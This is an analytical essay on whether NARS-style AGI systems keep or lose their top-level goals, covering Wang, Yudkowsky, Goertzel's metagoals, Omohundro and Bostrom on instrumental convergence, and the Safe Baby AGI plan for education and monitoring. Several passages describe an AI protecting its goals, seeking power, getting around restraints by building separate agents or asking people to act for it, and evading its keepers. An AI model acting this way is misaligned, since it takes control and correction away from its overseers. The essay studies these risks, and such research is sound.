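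Whether input goals lose their dominance depends on how a system ranks its goals and what it forgets. In NARS, an input goal loses priority over time and competes with derived goals that have their own lifespans. Wang expects that a system may eventually settle into a fairly stable set of long-term goals, which becomes part of its "personality", but he denies that the original goals must dominate. This follows from how NARS manages its memory. Limited memory forces a system to forget something, but another finite system could permanently reserve space for its input goals. Ten of them would take up only 0.1% of a memory that holds 10,000 items.

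The premises give much less support to the claim that no design can keep a top-level goal in control. Yudkowsky's example of simple goal-directed behaviour is a thermostat that turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72. It has almost no knowledge or computing power, yet its goal never changes. Wang would reply, fairly, that a thermostat is not intelligent, but then the loss of the goal must come from generality, not just from limited knowledge and resources. A general system does need derived goals and fallible beliefs, but this does not mean that it must lose its top-level goal.

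Wang also treats a possible outcome as inevitable. He argues that without sufficient knowledge nobody can rule out a derived goal that defeats its parent. *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, quoted at length in the forum thread *[link] Pei Wang*, makes a similarly cautious claim, that there is "no guarantee" of logical consistency between derived goals and input goals. The lack of a guarantee does not make failure certain in any one case.

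Suppose that each derived goal has a one in a thousand chance of coming to conflict with its parent goal, independently of the others. A system that derives 10,000 goals then has a 99.995% chance of producing at least one that does. So alienated goals may well be inevitable at times in a system that derives many goals. But one alienated goal among 10,000 does not stop the input goals from controlling the system, especially if the system can find it and drop it.

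### Subgoals with borrowed value

In Yudkowsky's design, a subgoal's value derives entirely from its parent goal, and lasts only while the parent remains desirable and the system still expects the subgoal to lead to it. He illustrates this with an action that is worth 23.75 if the system takes it and 8.94 if it does not, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to the action is therefore worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If the action's value later falls to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and the event's value falls to 8.35.

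A robot built this way would stop wanting to dock once a cable kept it charged and it had no other use for the dock. Unlike a NARS, it would have no old evidence to overcome, because it would value docking only for what it now expects docking to achieve.

The design also handles chains that fail as a whole even though each link is normally reliable. Clearing the corridor normally leads to docking, and docking normally leads to charging, but suppose moving the boxes pulls the dock's plug out of the wall. Yudkowsky says that the system should not pass value down the whole chain in such a case. To apply this to the dock, the robot would have to know about the plug.

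Yudkowsky allowed for limited resources. He described subgoals as stored intermediate results, which save a system from recalculating how each action would affect its top-level goal. Real machines need subgoals because they lack the computing power to do without them. He acknowledged that a stored subgoal can be out of date when the system has not yet updated it to reflect a change.

His remedy was for the system to put less effort into inventing a plan than into approving it. The system would use quick rules of thumb to form a plan, then check the complete path from the subgoal to the top-level goal before acting. It would look furthest ahead when an action might have large or irreversible effects. Dropping a refrigerator from a third-floor window calls for more thought than opening a bottle of Coke, and the system could distinguish such actions by a rough measure such as the amount of matter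 affected.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky claimed that a well-designed AI with such a goal system would never be more than 1% slower than one whose goals gain value by association. The figure was a guess, since nobody had built either kind of AI. The design is still a direct alternative to Wang's because it allows for limited resources and fallible beliefs without making derived goals independent.

Yudkowsky's design fixes the structure of the goal system, in which every other goal gets its value from friendliness, but it lets the wording of that top-level goal change. He expected programmers to make mistakes when they described friendliness, and he wanted the machine to help correct them.

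### What a check would cost

Part of Wang's argument for independent derived goals is that remembering where they came from takes resources. Yudkowsky's check doesn't need that record because it depends only on a goal's expected effects. Before going to dock, the robot only has to check whether docking would now help with anything its users want.

Answering that question often takes much less computation than finding the plan. A program that searches for a long time before it finds a way to reshape a toothbrush into a screwdriver should need far fewer steps to confirm that the tool would turn the screw. The robot with the cable already believes that it is charged, so a brief check could show that going to the dock would gain it nothing.

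The check could also preserve the advantage Wang sees in keeping old goals. When the check fails, the robot could keep the goal of docking in memory without acting on it, and use it again if the cable broke. Wang's argument supports storing a derived goal after its parent goal is gone, but it does not justify acting on the derived goal without checking what purpose it now serves.

Such a check would sometimes miss bad goals. It would use the same beliefs as the plan, so it could not detect any harm the robot did not know about. A car with a pedestrian in front of it has no time for a long check, and a system with thousands of input goals could compare an action with only a few of them. Even so, a system that checked its high-stakes actions would drift less than one that checked nothing.

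Another option is to leave the rules of NARS alone and have the user enter the charging goal again every day. This would keep the goal in memory and raise its confidence, because each entry adds nine pieces of evidence. It would do less to keep the goal in control. Suppose that driving to the dock unplugs the cable, and that the robot believes, at (1.0, 0.9), that staying away from the dock will keep it charged. The deduction formula then gives it this much evidence against docking:

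| Times the user has entered the goal | Confidence of the charging goal | Pieces of evidence against docking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 8.1 |
| No limit | approaches 1 | approaches 9.0 |

A robot with ten independent derivations of the docking goal needed 3.0 pieces of contrary evidence to stop, so a single entry would be enough. A robot with 28 derivations needed 9.1, and no number of entries would be enough, because the robot's belief about the cable has the weight of only nine pieces of evidence. The calculation also favors the user by assuming that the robot looks for threats to a goal it has already achieved, when NARS normally moves on from such a goal. Keeping an input goal strong is therefore easier than making the system's other goals subordinate to it.

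### Would a checked system still be intelligent?

Wang considers preventing alienation by letting a system derive only goals that it can prove consistent with its original goals. He grants that engineers could do this, but says it would produce only systems without any intelligence, like conventional computers that do what their users literally ask.

Wang is right about proof, because the robot's belief that docking leads to charging has a truth-value of only (0.9, 0.9), so it cannot prove that docking will charge it. If it needed a proof, it would never dock. But it could estimate how likely docking is to help, and not dock if the estimate is too low. Wang's reply leaves out the wide range of options like this one, between proving that every derived goal is safe and not checking derived goals against the original goals at all.

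NARS already evaluates derived goals without requiring proof. It weighs each one against other reasons, compares the result with a threshold and checks whether the goal is already true. Wang does not think these fallible steps make NARS an ordinary computer, and adding a fallible check against the input goals would hardly do so either.

Wang's definition of intelligence requires a system to accept tasks of any content, including tasks that conflict with a protected goal. This need not exclude such a goal, because NARS can accept a task without carrying it out, as it does whenever a goal falls below the threshold. Wang also regards NARS as adaptive even though its inference rules and control routine are permanent. A designer could put the check in the control routine, where experience would not alter it.

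Wang's deeper disagreement with Yudkowsky is about the standard that such a check would use. Yudkowsky wrote that the ideal is easy to state mathematically. If $v_i$ is the desirability of top-level goal $i$ and $F_i(s)$ is how far the world-state $s$ fulfils it, the desirability of an action $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_i v_i F_i(s),$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to that state. The formula contains no subgoals. A real system could not calculate it in full, but Yudkowsky thought that the system should treat its working goals as an approximation to it.

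Wang and Hammer reject such formulas even as ideals. They argue that deciding well with sufficient resources and deciding well without them are different problems that need different solutions. They add that an AGI's goals may have no common measure, and that converting them all into money, for example, is not always natural or justified. They conclude that the goals active at the moment are what matter, and that these may have become inconsistent with the goal they came from.

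A system with limited knowledge and resources could still use its top-level goal to correct its most important mistakes. Similarly, a company that cannot audit every payment can audit the largest ones without a complete theory of what the company is worth. Wang and Hammer's argument also relies on the premise that an AGI's goals change over time, so it is not an independent reason to believe that they must change.

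The lack of a common measure is a harder problem. If the top-level goal is to "serve people", and an action would help some people and harm others, the check may give no clear answer. Yudkowsky's design depends on someone solving this problem, or on the machine itself learning to solve it. Unlimited memory and speed would not solve it, so it is a separate objection from Wang's argument about resources.

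### When the goal stays fixed but its meaning changes

Wang also argues that a fixed goal would not determine a machine's behaviour. As he told Muehlhauser, a machine with the right goals can still do harm out of ignorance. He is right, so keeping a goal fixed is not enough for safety, but this does not show that a goal cannot be kept fixed.

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes more precisely how learning can change what an agent pursues, including in designs very different from NARS. One process, called motivation drift, closely resembles goal alienation. In people, anything that reliably predicts a reward can become rewarding itself. This is how people learn to pursue money, and perhaps why some people collect stamps even when their neighbours are hungry.

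The obvious way to prevent motivation drift is to fix the agent's goals permanently and have it predict, each time, how an action would affect them. The agent then never comes to value something merely because it has been useful. Herd and colleagues think this would eliminate drift, so they disagree with Wang, who thinks some form of it is inevitable.

However, they argue that permanent goals worsen another problem, which they call representation drift. An agent revises its picture of the world as it learns, and the same goal can then require different behaviour. Someone who follows the rule "protect pets" will start to protect cows after deciding that cows are pets. An agent told to make diamonds may misread its goal when it learns that carbon atoms have smaller parts. An agent told to make people happy might begin in conventional ways and later conclude that forcing heroin on them would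 work better.

The same difficulty would arise in NARS if a designer protected one of its input goals. How the system pursues the goal "serve people" depends on its beliefs about people and serving them, which change with experience. The protected statement could therefore lead the system to act differently over time.

Herd and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that motivation drift partly protects people from representation drift. Their example is a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. This person first valued helping the poor as a way of following God's word but came to value it for its own sake, so the value survives the loss of faith. If they are right, goal alienation can sometimes preserve what a system's designers wanted after the system has reinterpreted its original goal.

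They are also closer to Wang than Yudkowsky was on how much limited computing power matters. Predicting all the consequences of every action takes far more computing power than relying on what has been rewarding in the past, and making such predictions for every passing thought might be prohibitively slow. As a compromise, they propose that the agent use learned associations to choose what to think about, but make a full prediction before it acts. Yudkowsky similarly separated inventing a plan from approving it. Neither proposal includes a measurement of how much computation it would need in a working general system.

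Their chapter ends with a dilemma between two kinds of agent. A human-like agent risks motivation drift and may deliberately edit its goals to make them easier to satisfy. An agent with permanent goals largely avoids these risks but may come to interpret its goals disastrously. Designers can choose between these dangers, so limited resources do not force every system into the same one.

### Goals about how goals may change

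An AGI that starts with one top-level goal and gradually modifies its own code may end up with different goals because the changes have unintended effects. Goertzel (2008) calls this "goal drift" in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*. NARS cannot alter its control routine, so it does not drift in this way.

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, doubts that permanent components or guardrails would control such a system. He argues that its adaptable parts will often find ways around the permanent ones, and that it could ask, bribe or negotiate with people to change them. His argument would also apply to a permanent check on derived goals. It is a better reason than limited memory to doubt that a top-level goal can stay in control forever, because the danger he describes grows as the system becomes more capable.

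Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes to give the system a goal about its own goals. Write $G(t)$ for its goals at time $t$, and $d$ for a measure of how much two sets of goals differ. The simplest metagoal tells the system to modify itself so that

$$d(G(t+N),\,G(t)) < c \cdot d(G(t),\,G(t-N)), \qquad c < 1.$$

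Each change in the system's goals over a period of length $N$ must be less than $c$ times the previous change. If the first change has size 1 and $c$ is 0.8, the second is smaller than 0.8, the third is smaller than 0.64, and so on, so the changes can never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If $c$ is 0.5, the limit is 2.

The condition compares each change only with the one before it, never with the original goals, so the system in the example could satisfy it and still settle almost five units from where it started. The metagoal therefore makes goals stop moving without ensuring that they stay where the designer put them.

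Random events keep disturbing the system, so Goertzel expects the changes to shrink to a small, steady level instead of disappearing. He argues informally that the metagoal will make the system's development a contraction on average, which means that two copies that start in different states will tend to become more alike. If so, a standard theorem implies that the system approaches a single stable pattern of behaviour from any starting point.

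This argument has two problems. First, two systems can each slow down their own changes without becoming more alike, so the metagoal alone does not produce a contraction. Second, if the system did approach the same pattern from any starting point, the goals its designers gave it would make no difference in the long run. To preserve a particular goal, the contraction would have to hold only among states close to that goal, so that the system returned to it after small disturbances.

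Goertzel lists several other ways the argument could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or random shocks might be stronger than its pull. A rare catastrophe could undo years of stability. The measure $d$ might miss important differences, and later modifications might gradually weaken the metagoal itself. He describes his proofs as rough sketches and says that absolute guarantees about AGI behaviour are unrealistic.

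Goertzel also describes metagoals that let goals evolve at a controlled pace. They steer the system towards a target for how much its goals may vary over a given period. He suspects that this is harder than keeping goals stable, and some versions need enough computing power to simulate many variants of the system. He therefore suggests a hybrid that falls back on simpler methods, including goal stability, when resources run short. Here scarcity can be a reason to keep goals fixed, which is nearly the reverse of Wang's argument. But the hybrid also lets the system abandon both stability and controlled change when survival or growth seems impossible under them, so it would not guarantee a fixed top-level goal either.

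Goertzel (2026), in *Goals That Grow Back*, extends the idea to changes a system does not choose, such as damage and forgetting. These are closer to what happens in NARS, where an input goal can disappear because other items push it out of memory. He says a system "possesses" a goal if its ordinary processes would rebuild the goal after someone deleted its explicit statement. A system that vets its deliberate modifications but cannot repair its goals will slowly lose them through damage and forgetting.

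The outcome then depends on whether repair keeps pace with change. Suppose each round of damage and modification moves a system one unit away from its goal, and repair then removes half of the total distance. The distance never exceeds two units. If repair instead removes a fixed 0.9 units each time, the system drifts by only 0.1 units per round but is 100 units away after 1,000 rounds.

Repair takes processing time, and in a system where everything competes for attention, other work could crowd it out. Goertzel proposes guaranteeing repair a minimum share of resources that it does not have to compete for. A finite system can do this, though it leaves less for everything else. The share needed would have to be found by experiment. He proposes copying an agent, deleting a goal from the copy, and recording whether the goal returns and how long it takes. In his post, he gives no results but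 says the experiments will be done soon.

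## Whether such a system would protect its goals or seek power

A system might protect its goals even if its designers never told it to, because it is more likely to achieve a goal that it keeps. Muehlhauser used this argument against Wang in April 2012. It is part of a wider theory that agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same things, including resources and their own survival. If the theory holds for NARS, a capable version would preserve its goals, contrary to what Wang expects, and might compete with people for power.

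### Goals that serve almost any other goal

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, set out the theory in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), published in a conference volume that Wang co-edited. The paper describes several "drives", tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's standard example is a robot that only wants to win at chess. It would win no more games if someone turned it off, so it has a reason to resist. More computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire some, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it harms in the process. In the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he applied the argument to almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all those discussed at the conference.

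The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to his "instrumental convergence thesis", some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and most people have good reasons to fill in a tax return without having a drive to do it. Likewise, an agent needs no survival instinct to protect itself, only a goal that extends into the future and a belief that it can do more for that goal if it still exists.

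NARS can make this inference with its ordinary rules, just as it derives docking from charging. Omohundro also makes the stronger claim that self-improving systems will come to act as if they were maximising a utility function. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, spending its money without reaching anywhere it likes better. Omohundro expects that a system able to examine its own design will remove such weaknesses before anyone exploits them. If he is right, a sufficiently capable NARS would become the kind of agent that Wang and Hammer say an AGI cannot be.

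NARS cannot rewrite its control routine, but Omohundro thinks that an intelligent system would treat such a barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another program to do the modified computation. He adds, however, that the system would remove its irrationalities only if this did not take too many resources. Finding every conflict among thousands of desires would be a heavy computational load for a system with limited resources. Bostrom notes that an agent loses little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent if it does not expect to bet against a clever bookmaker. A capable NARS could therefore remain inconsistent and still seek resources, which requires only a goal and a belief about what would help achieve it.

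### The reason to keep a final goal

Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's interest in keeping its final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it keeps them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them, which is a disaster judged by its original goal. Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. He considers goal-content integrity more basic than survival in one respect, because a program that can copy itself exactly may not need any particular copy to last, as long as something continues to pursue its goals.

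Muehlhauser referred Wang to Bostrom's paper early in their exchange. Wang replied that he could not access it but guessed that Bostrom had made additional assumptions. On 19 April, Muehlhauser quoted the passage about final goals to support his view that an AGI would preserve them, and Wang closed the discussion the next day without answering this point.

Bostrom lists four reasons an agent might change its final goals: to make a promise credible, because others care what its goals are, because it wants to become a different kind of agent, or because storing part of its goals takes more resources than it is worth. Omohundro also mentions the storage reason but thinks it is unlikely to matter. It matters more for NARS, which deletes items whenever its memory is full. But a few important input goals take up very little space, so saving space is a better reason to lose minor goals than major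 ones.

### Where a goal came from and what it is for

One reader of the 2012 exchange complained that Wang did not distinguish instrumental goals from ultimate ones, and suggested that this explained the confusion. The reader later found that Wang's online book divides goals into original and derivative ones, but thought this was not quite the same distinction. Another reader gave the example of someone who drops out of a PhD and takes up surfing. Both plans may have been means to the same end, such as being happy.

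A goal's origin is different from its purpose. For example, a user might ask a robot to clear a corridor only because visitors are coming. The robot's original goal is then instrumental from the user's point of view.

But Wang does use the readers' distinction. *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes a derived goal as a means to an end, and goal alienation as the case where this relation has become "merely historical". The surfing example does not refute his account, because happiness remains the end throughout.

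Wang does not explain which goals a system would protect. Bostrom's agent protects its final goals, but NARS does not label any goal as final. A robot that had lost the charging goal but still wanted to dock could therefore derive a reason to keep wanting to dock. If NARS became able to protect its goals only after years of experience, it would protect whatever goals it had by then, including any alienated from the goals its users gave it.

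### When "keep my goals" would win

In NARS, keeping a goal would be a derived goal, with no special authority over the others. Suppose the robot believes, at (0.9, 0.9), that still having the charging goal next month will lead to being charged next month. If it also wants, at the default strength, to be charged then, it derives the goal of keeping the charging goal, and this derived goal has a strength of (0.9, 0.729). As with docking, one reason of this strength falls just short of a threshold of 0.8, and a second, independent reason would be enough to make the robot act.

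The robot has no obvious solution. It cannot switch off forgetting, which is part of the control routine. It could ask its user to repeat the request every morning, or leave itself a note at the dock. But if the user had also asked for quiet, that request could outweigh the goal of asking for reminders, as it did the goal of docking.

The robot would also need to know something about its own goals. NARS records some of its internal activity, so it can form beliefs about what it wants. The robot would have more trouble learning what happens when a goal disappears, because once it has deleted the charging goal, it no longer has that reason to check whether it is charged. It would need a separate memory of having had the goal, or a person to tell it.

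Another difficulty is that the charging goal is still in memory, so the goal of keeping it is already satisfied, and NARS normally moves on from satisfied goals. The robot would have to treat losing the goal as something to prevent. Under Xu's rules for prevention, it could do this only after seeing some goals fade when nobody repeated them and others last when somebody did.

One of the system's goals might also give it a reason to drop another. For example, the robot could keep the room quiet more easily if it no longer wanted to use its noisy dock. An agent with a single final goal has no such conflict. Bostrom similarly notes that people may want to change some of their final goals to make them more consistent.

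### Whether a more capable system would stop its own drift

A more capable system would overcome many of these difficulties, since most of them come from a lack of knowledge. Bostrom expects an agent to be more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons the more intelligent it is. A NARS that could read its own design report would learn that unused goals fade and that derived goals can outlast the goals they came from.

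Wang objected to Yudkowsky that nobody can assume a system will accurately know the consequences of its actions unless it is an axiomatic system with unlimited resources. A NARS therefore could not predict exactly which goals it would have in ten years, but it would not need to do so to protect its current goals. People who expect to be tempted to spend their savings can lock the money away without knowing what will tempt them. The robot would only need to expect that it will do less about charging next year if nobody reminds it. It could estimate this from experience, as an uncertain belief like all its others.

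Whether the robot acted on this prediction would depend on what it wanted. If all its goals concerned the next hour, it would have little reason to care what its goals will be next year. If it wanted to do whatever its users ask at the time, it would have a reason to drop old requests. People sometimes knowingly accept a change in their values. In Bostrom's example, someone who may not particularly like children decides to have one, predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

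A capable NARS that had strong long-term goals and could refresh them with little computation would probably try to slow their drift. This counts against Wang's view that a system's goals must keep changing with experience. But it is not enough to establish Muehlhauser's argument, because the goal of preventing drift would normally start with lower priority than the goals it protects and could fade before they do. Goertzel's proposal to reserve resources for goal repair avoids this problem, but a designer would have to build it in.

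### Wang's answer about power

Wang answered Omohundro later in 2012, in the discussion section of *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, which the forum thread *[link] Pei Wang* reproduces. He granted that an AGI is very likely to derive the goals of protecting itself and acquiring resources, whatever input goals it has. But he called this "only half of the story", because a system with such a goal need not pursue it at all costs. Everyone has some goals that would be dangerous if nothing else mattered to them. In his view, the solution for both people and machines is to keep these goals from becoming dominant, not to keep them from forming. His reply does not address the argument that an agent will preserve its goals.

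Omohundro's theory leaves room for this answer. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) repeats that a system will act on its drives unless something explicitly contradicts them, and a competing goal could do that. The disagreement is about how reliable that restraint would be. In his talk, Omohundro imagined designers who give a system a revulsion against changing its own code. He expected it to find a way around the feeling, for example by building a separate agent to make the changes. A robot with the goal of not taking other robots' batteries might likewise ask a visitor to fetch one, because a restraining goal affects only the actions that the system believes would violate it.

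Wang's comparison with people is also less reassuring than it seems. A reader of his exchange with Muehlhauser asked how dangerous an average person would be with significantly superhuman power. Bostrom notes that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources if it lacks an easy way to do so, or if it competes with others of similar power. Most people are in that position, so their restraint may come as much from limited opportunities as from a healthy balance of goals. A much more powerful machine would not have the same limits.

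### How a resource goal gathers support

The robot's store room contains a spare battery that belongs to another robot. Taking it would help with almost every task, so each task gives the robot a reason to take it. Suppose each reason is as strong as a single derivation of the docking goal, with the weight of 2.7 pieces of evidence, of which 2.43 are positive. The user forbids the robot to take the battery, which counts as purely negative evidence. If there are $n$ independent tasks and the threshold is 0.8, the prohibition holds only if its weight is at least

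$$x = \frac{2.43n + 0.5}{0.8} - (2.7n + 1) \approx 0.34n - 0.38.$$

| Tasks that the battery would help | Expectation without the prohibition | Contrary evidence needed | Confidence the prohibition needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.886 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 33.4 | 0.971 |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 337.1 | 0.997 |

NARS averages its reasons, so the expectation never rises above 0.9, however many tasks the battery would help. An agent that maximises expected utility would instead add up the benefits to all the tasks. The desire for the battery is hardly stronger in a NARS with 1,000 tasks than in one with ten, but the user needs over 100 times as much contrary evidence to stop the system with 1,000. An instruction at the default strength fails once there are 28 tasks, and one with a confidence of 0.99 holds for up to 294.

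The calculation assumes that the robot learned separately, for each task, that more power helps. If it relied on one general belief that power helps with everything, the derivations would share evidence, and NARS would not merge them unless its check for shared evidence missed the overlap. A robot with long experience of many jobs could therefore develop a desire for power that is much harder to change than that of a new robot that had only read the general claim in Omohundro's paper.

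Wang relies on other goals to oppose the resource goal, but the resource goal gains support more easily. Almost any task can support having more power, whereas opposition has to come from particular goals, such as respecting other people's property, together with beliefs about how a particular action would undermine those goals. NARS also has to consider those goals before it acts. *A General Theory of Intelligence* measures a goal's dominance by its priority, and repeated derivation raises priority as well as confidence. Five derivations, each with a priority of 0.5, would give a combined priority of about 0.97. NARS would then return to the resource goal often, and the goal might pass the threshold before NARS had considered the reasons against it.

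Some features of NARS do limit the search for resources. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, because each check slightly raises the chance that it has succeeded and it has no other goal to pursue. A NARS with the goal of a full battery would stop pursuing that goal once it was confident that the battery was full. If no other desire passed the threshold, it would do nothing.

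This protection works only for goals that can be satisfied, such as "have a full battery", and not for open-ended ones such as "have more power than now". Wang also says that no goal stays dominant forever, but the robot could still do something irreversible while the resource goal is dominant. Wang's aim of preventing dominance is sensible, but the rules of NARS treat a goal that serves many others as better supported rather than more dangerous.

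### Several goals as a safeguard

In *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017), Mark Muraven, a psychologist at the University at Albany, makes a fuller case for the kind of restraint Wang has in mind. He proposes giving artificial agents several independent goals that compete with one another, as people's goals do. If designers describe one goal badly, the mistake should affect the system less than it would if that were the only goal.

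Competition should also prevent an agent from pursuing one goal obsessively. In Muraven's account, people switch goals when they satisfy one, when something blocks it, or when they notice a chance to pursue something more important. They also tire of holding back their other goals, so they eventually stop even a pleasant and successful activity. NARS does something roughly similar by lowering a goal's priority after processing it, which gives other goals a turn.

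Muraven acknowledges that such an agent would be distractible, less efficient and prone to giving up. Designers would find it hard to verify, and each copy might need its own tests because its goals would depend on its training. He also says that removing or changing a goal after training would probably make the system fail catastrophically. He sees this resistance to change as a source of stability, but it would be a serious drawback for anyone who needed to correct a goal. He bases his argument on research on people and reports no test of an artificial agent built this way.

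Having many goals protects an agent against a mistake in one of them, but much less against pursuing something that would help achieve nearly all of them. Muraven reports that people may place more value on an outcome that serves several goals at once, as power does. He would base an agent's goals on a list of human motives that includes dominance, gaining control and increasing one's resources. He does allow for ethical rules that override every other goal, which designers could program in or teach. Competition among goals would then not be the agent's only restraint, but its designers would have to keep those rules in control permanently, which Wang says they cannot do.

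## Whether such a system can be predicted and steered

If no rule can control a machine permanently, its makers need another way to influence what it does, and Wang proposes education. He argues in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that intelligence is morally neutral, because a system's goals, beliefs and actions come mainly from its experience. To control its behaviour, people therefore have to control that experience, above all at the beginning.

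### Education instead of goal design

Wang describes five stages in the life of a NARS. The table applies them to the charging robot.

| Stage | What the robot gets | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic core | Inference rules and control routine, the same in every NARS apart from some settings | Designers, permanently |
| Executable operations | Driving, lifting boxes, sounding the horn | Whoever builds the robot's body and tools |
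| Initial memory | Nothing, or some starting goals and beliefs | Designers, but later experience can revise it |
| Education | Prepared lessons, or contact only with a tutor | Tutors |
| Exploration | Unrestricted work in the building | Nobody fully |

The tutor can be a person or another computer, and education can alternate with exploration. Wang would load the initial memory with goals and beliefs in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people, along with many more detailed requirements. The robot can later revise these, like anything else in its memory.

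According to Wang, a NARS has to be taught, not just loaded with a list of statements, because it actively processes its lessons and organises its memory around them. A tutor therefore needs a plan and a good understanding of how the system usually handles new material. Once a system is properly educated, its makers can copy its memory into another system, which then skips the education stage. Any mistakes in the education would be copied too, and the two systems would begin to differ as soon as they had different experiences.

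Wang's objection to Friendly AI also applies to education, because people who disagree about a machine's goals will also disagree about what to teach it. Muehlhauser wanted researchers to work on this question before anyone built an AGI, but Wang expected to learn most of what matters about education by interacting with "baby AGIs".

### What the tutors cannot control

Wang writes in *NARS in the Future*, the last chapter of his 2006 book about the system, that tutors will influence a NARS through education but will not completely control it. Engineers can train many other AI systems until their behaviour settles into a fixed pattern, but he does not expect this of NARS. He also says that NARS is too flexible for anyone to build in a foolproof safety device.

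*A General Theory of Intelligence* adds that nobody can fully control the experience of a sufficiently complicated system. If somebody did, the system's behaviour would be fully predictable, but the system could not be fully intelligent. Control over experience comes in degrees, however, so the choice between predictability and intelligence is less stark than this suggests. A robot that works in one building with the same twenty people will meet fewer surprises than one that reads the internet, and its owner may gladly accept its narrower experience.

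Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI*, make the most direct case that education can keep people safe. They argue that a new AGI will be relatively harmless because it will have little knowledge and few resources. At first, it could not charm its keepers into releasing it or hide how intelligent it is. Its keepers should be able to notice if it starts to acquire resources or learn dangerous skills, and they can intervene before it becomes a threat. The keepers should let it develop only as far as they are comfortable with. They can also teach it peaceful ways to achieve its goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships.

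The plan is sensible while the machine is weak. But Bieger and colleagues also say that nobody can predict the behaviour of such a system over the middle to long term, even with its full source code. Good behaviour during its education is therefore limited evidence of how it will behave later. The robot might leave other robots' batteries alone in its first month because it has only three tasks, then want them in its fifth year because it has a thousand. Its keepers would have to keep watching it long after its education ended, when it might be better at avoiding them.

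### The analogy with children

In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Wang compared the makers of an AGI to parents. He wrote that nobody can require parents to give birth only to a "safe baby" who will never become a criminal.

One reader thought this was a good reason not to build the machine. The reader wrote that people are terrible at educating children, who routinely grow up to be awful. A machine would also lack the predictable drives, such as fear of authority, and the physical limits that make most people behave acceptably in the end. The reader added that if Wang was right that safety could not be designed, that might be a reason to spend less on safety research, but it was no reason to continue capabilities research.

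Other readers replied that children on average become average people, not Genghis Khan, and that a machine's tutors would have advantages no parent has. They could monitor its thoughts, copy the versions that turned out well, and raise it in a controlled virtual world. They could also give it human-like drives and limits if these proved useful.

Another critic pointed out that nobody fully understands why teaching works on children. A machine with different senses, no hunger and no fear of predators might learn something different from the same lesson. A defender answered that people from stable, well-resourced homes tend not to become criminals, and that parents achieve this without a theory of how it works. This is true, but parents rely on the child already resembling them. Wang says that an AI will usually lack human biological and social experience, and that nobody should expect it to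 behave exactly like a human.

The critic also thought that a machine might think 10,000 times faster than a person, and that moral teaching would therefore come too late to change its initial goals. At that speed, a one-hour lesson would last more than a year for the machine. A NARS would have a different problem, because it could derive many goals between one sentence of the lesson and the next. The defender replied that engineers can always run the machine more slowly, but this works only as long as they are willing to give up the speed.

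The best reason to think that educating a machine could go better than raising a child is that tutors can copy the machine and compare the copies. How useful this is depends on whether they can tell which copies have turned out well.

### What a known goal allows people to predict

Muehlhauser agreed that nobody could predict exactly what an AGI would do, even if its final goals were fixed, but he thought that people who knew those goals could predict the result. For example, if a superintelligent machine's only final goal is to finish the video game Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, people can be fairly confident that it will, even though they cannot say which buttons it will press. The more knowledge and resources the machine has, the more confident they can be.

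The argument is sound if the goal is known and does not change, but it predicts only that someone will have finished the game. It doesn't predict whether the machine will take over other computers to guard against a power cut, which is the kind of side effect that worried Muehlhauser. A fixed goal can make a disaster predictable without making it less likely. Muehlhauser used the example to show how much depends on giving the machine the right goal, which he said nobody knew how to do.

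If the robot's goals depend on its experience, its makers can't make even this one prediction over long periods. A more capable Super Mario machine is more likely to reach a known result, but a more capable NARS may be better at pursuing goals that nobody foresaw. The robot's behavior is much easier to predict over short periods. If it strongly wants to be charged, believes that docking will charge it and has no strong reason against docking, it will probably dock in the next few minutes.

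For longer periods, the makers could use copies to estimate probabilities. Suppose they educate one robot, make 1,000 copies of its memory and run each for a simulated year of varied work. If no copy develops a dangerous goal, the makers can be about 95% confident that the risk per robot is below 0.3%, because at that risk the chance of no failures would be $(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$. A risk just below 0.3% would still mean as many as about 30 failures a year among 10,000 robots. The estimate assumes that the simulated year resembles the real one and that the makers can recognise a dangerous goal.

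### Reading a system's goals

NARS stores its goals in a form that people can read, which partly makes up for this unpredictability. An engineer could list every desire with an expectation above the threshold for action, compare today's list with yesterday's, and find that the robot has a new goal of getting the spare battery, possibly before the robot acts on it.

The list would show the robot's current goals but not those it will have after another year. It would also omit goals that the robot has not yet derived but could derive in a few steps from its present beliefs. Checking for those would mean running the system's reasoning ahead of time, and a large memory allows far too many combinations to try them all.

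A familiar word on the list could also mislead the engineer, because in NARS a term's meaning depends on how the system's experience relates it to other terms. A goal that reads "help the staff" might look reassuring even if the robot has come to count only the night cleaner as staff. To discover this, the engineer would also have to read the beliefs attached to "staff".

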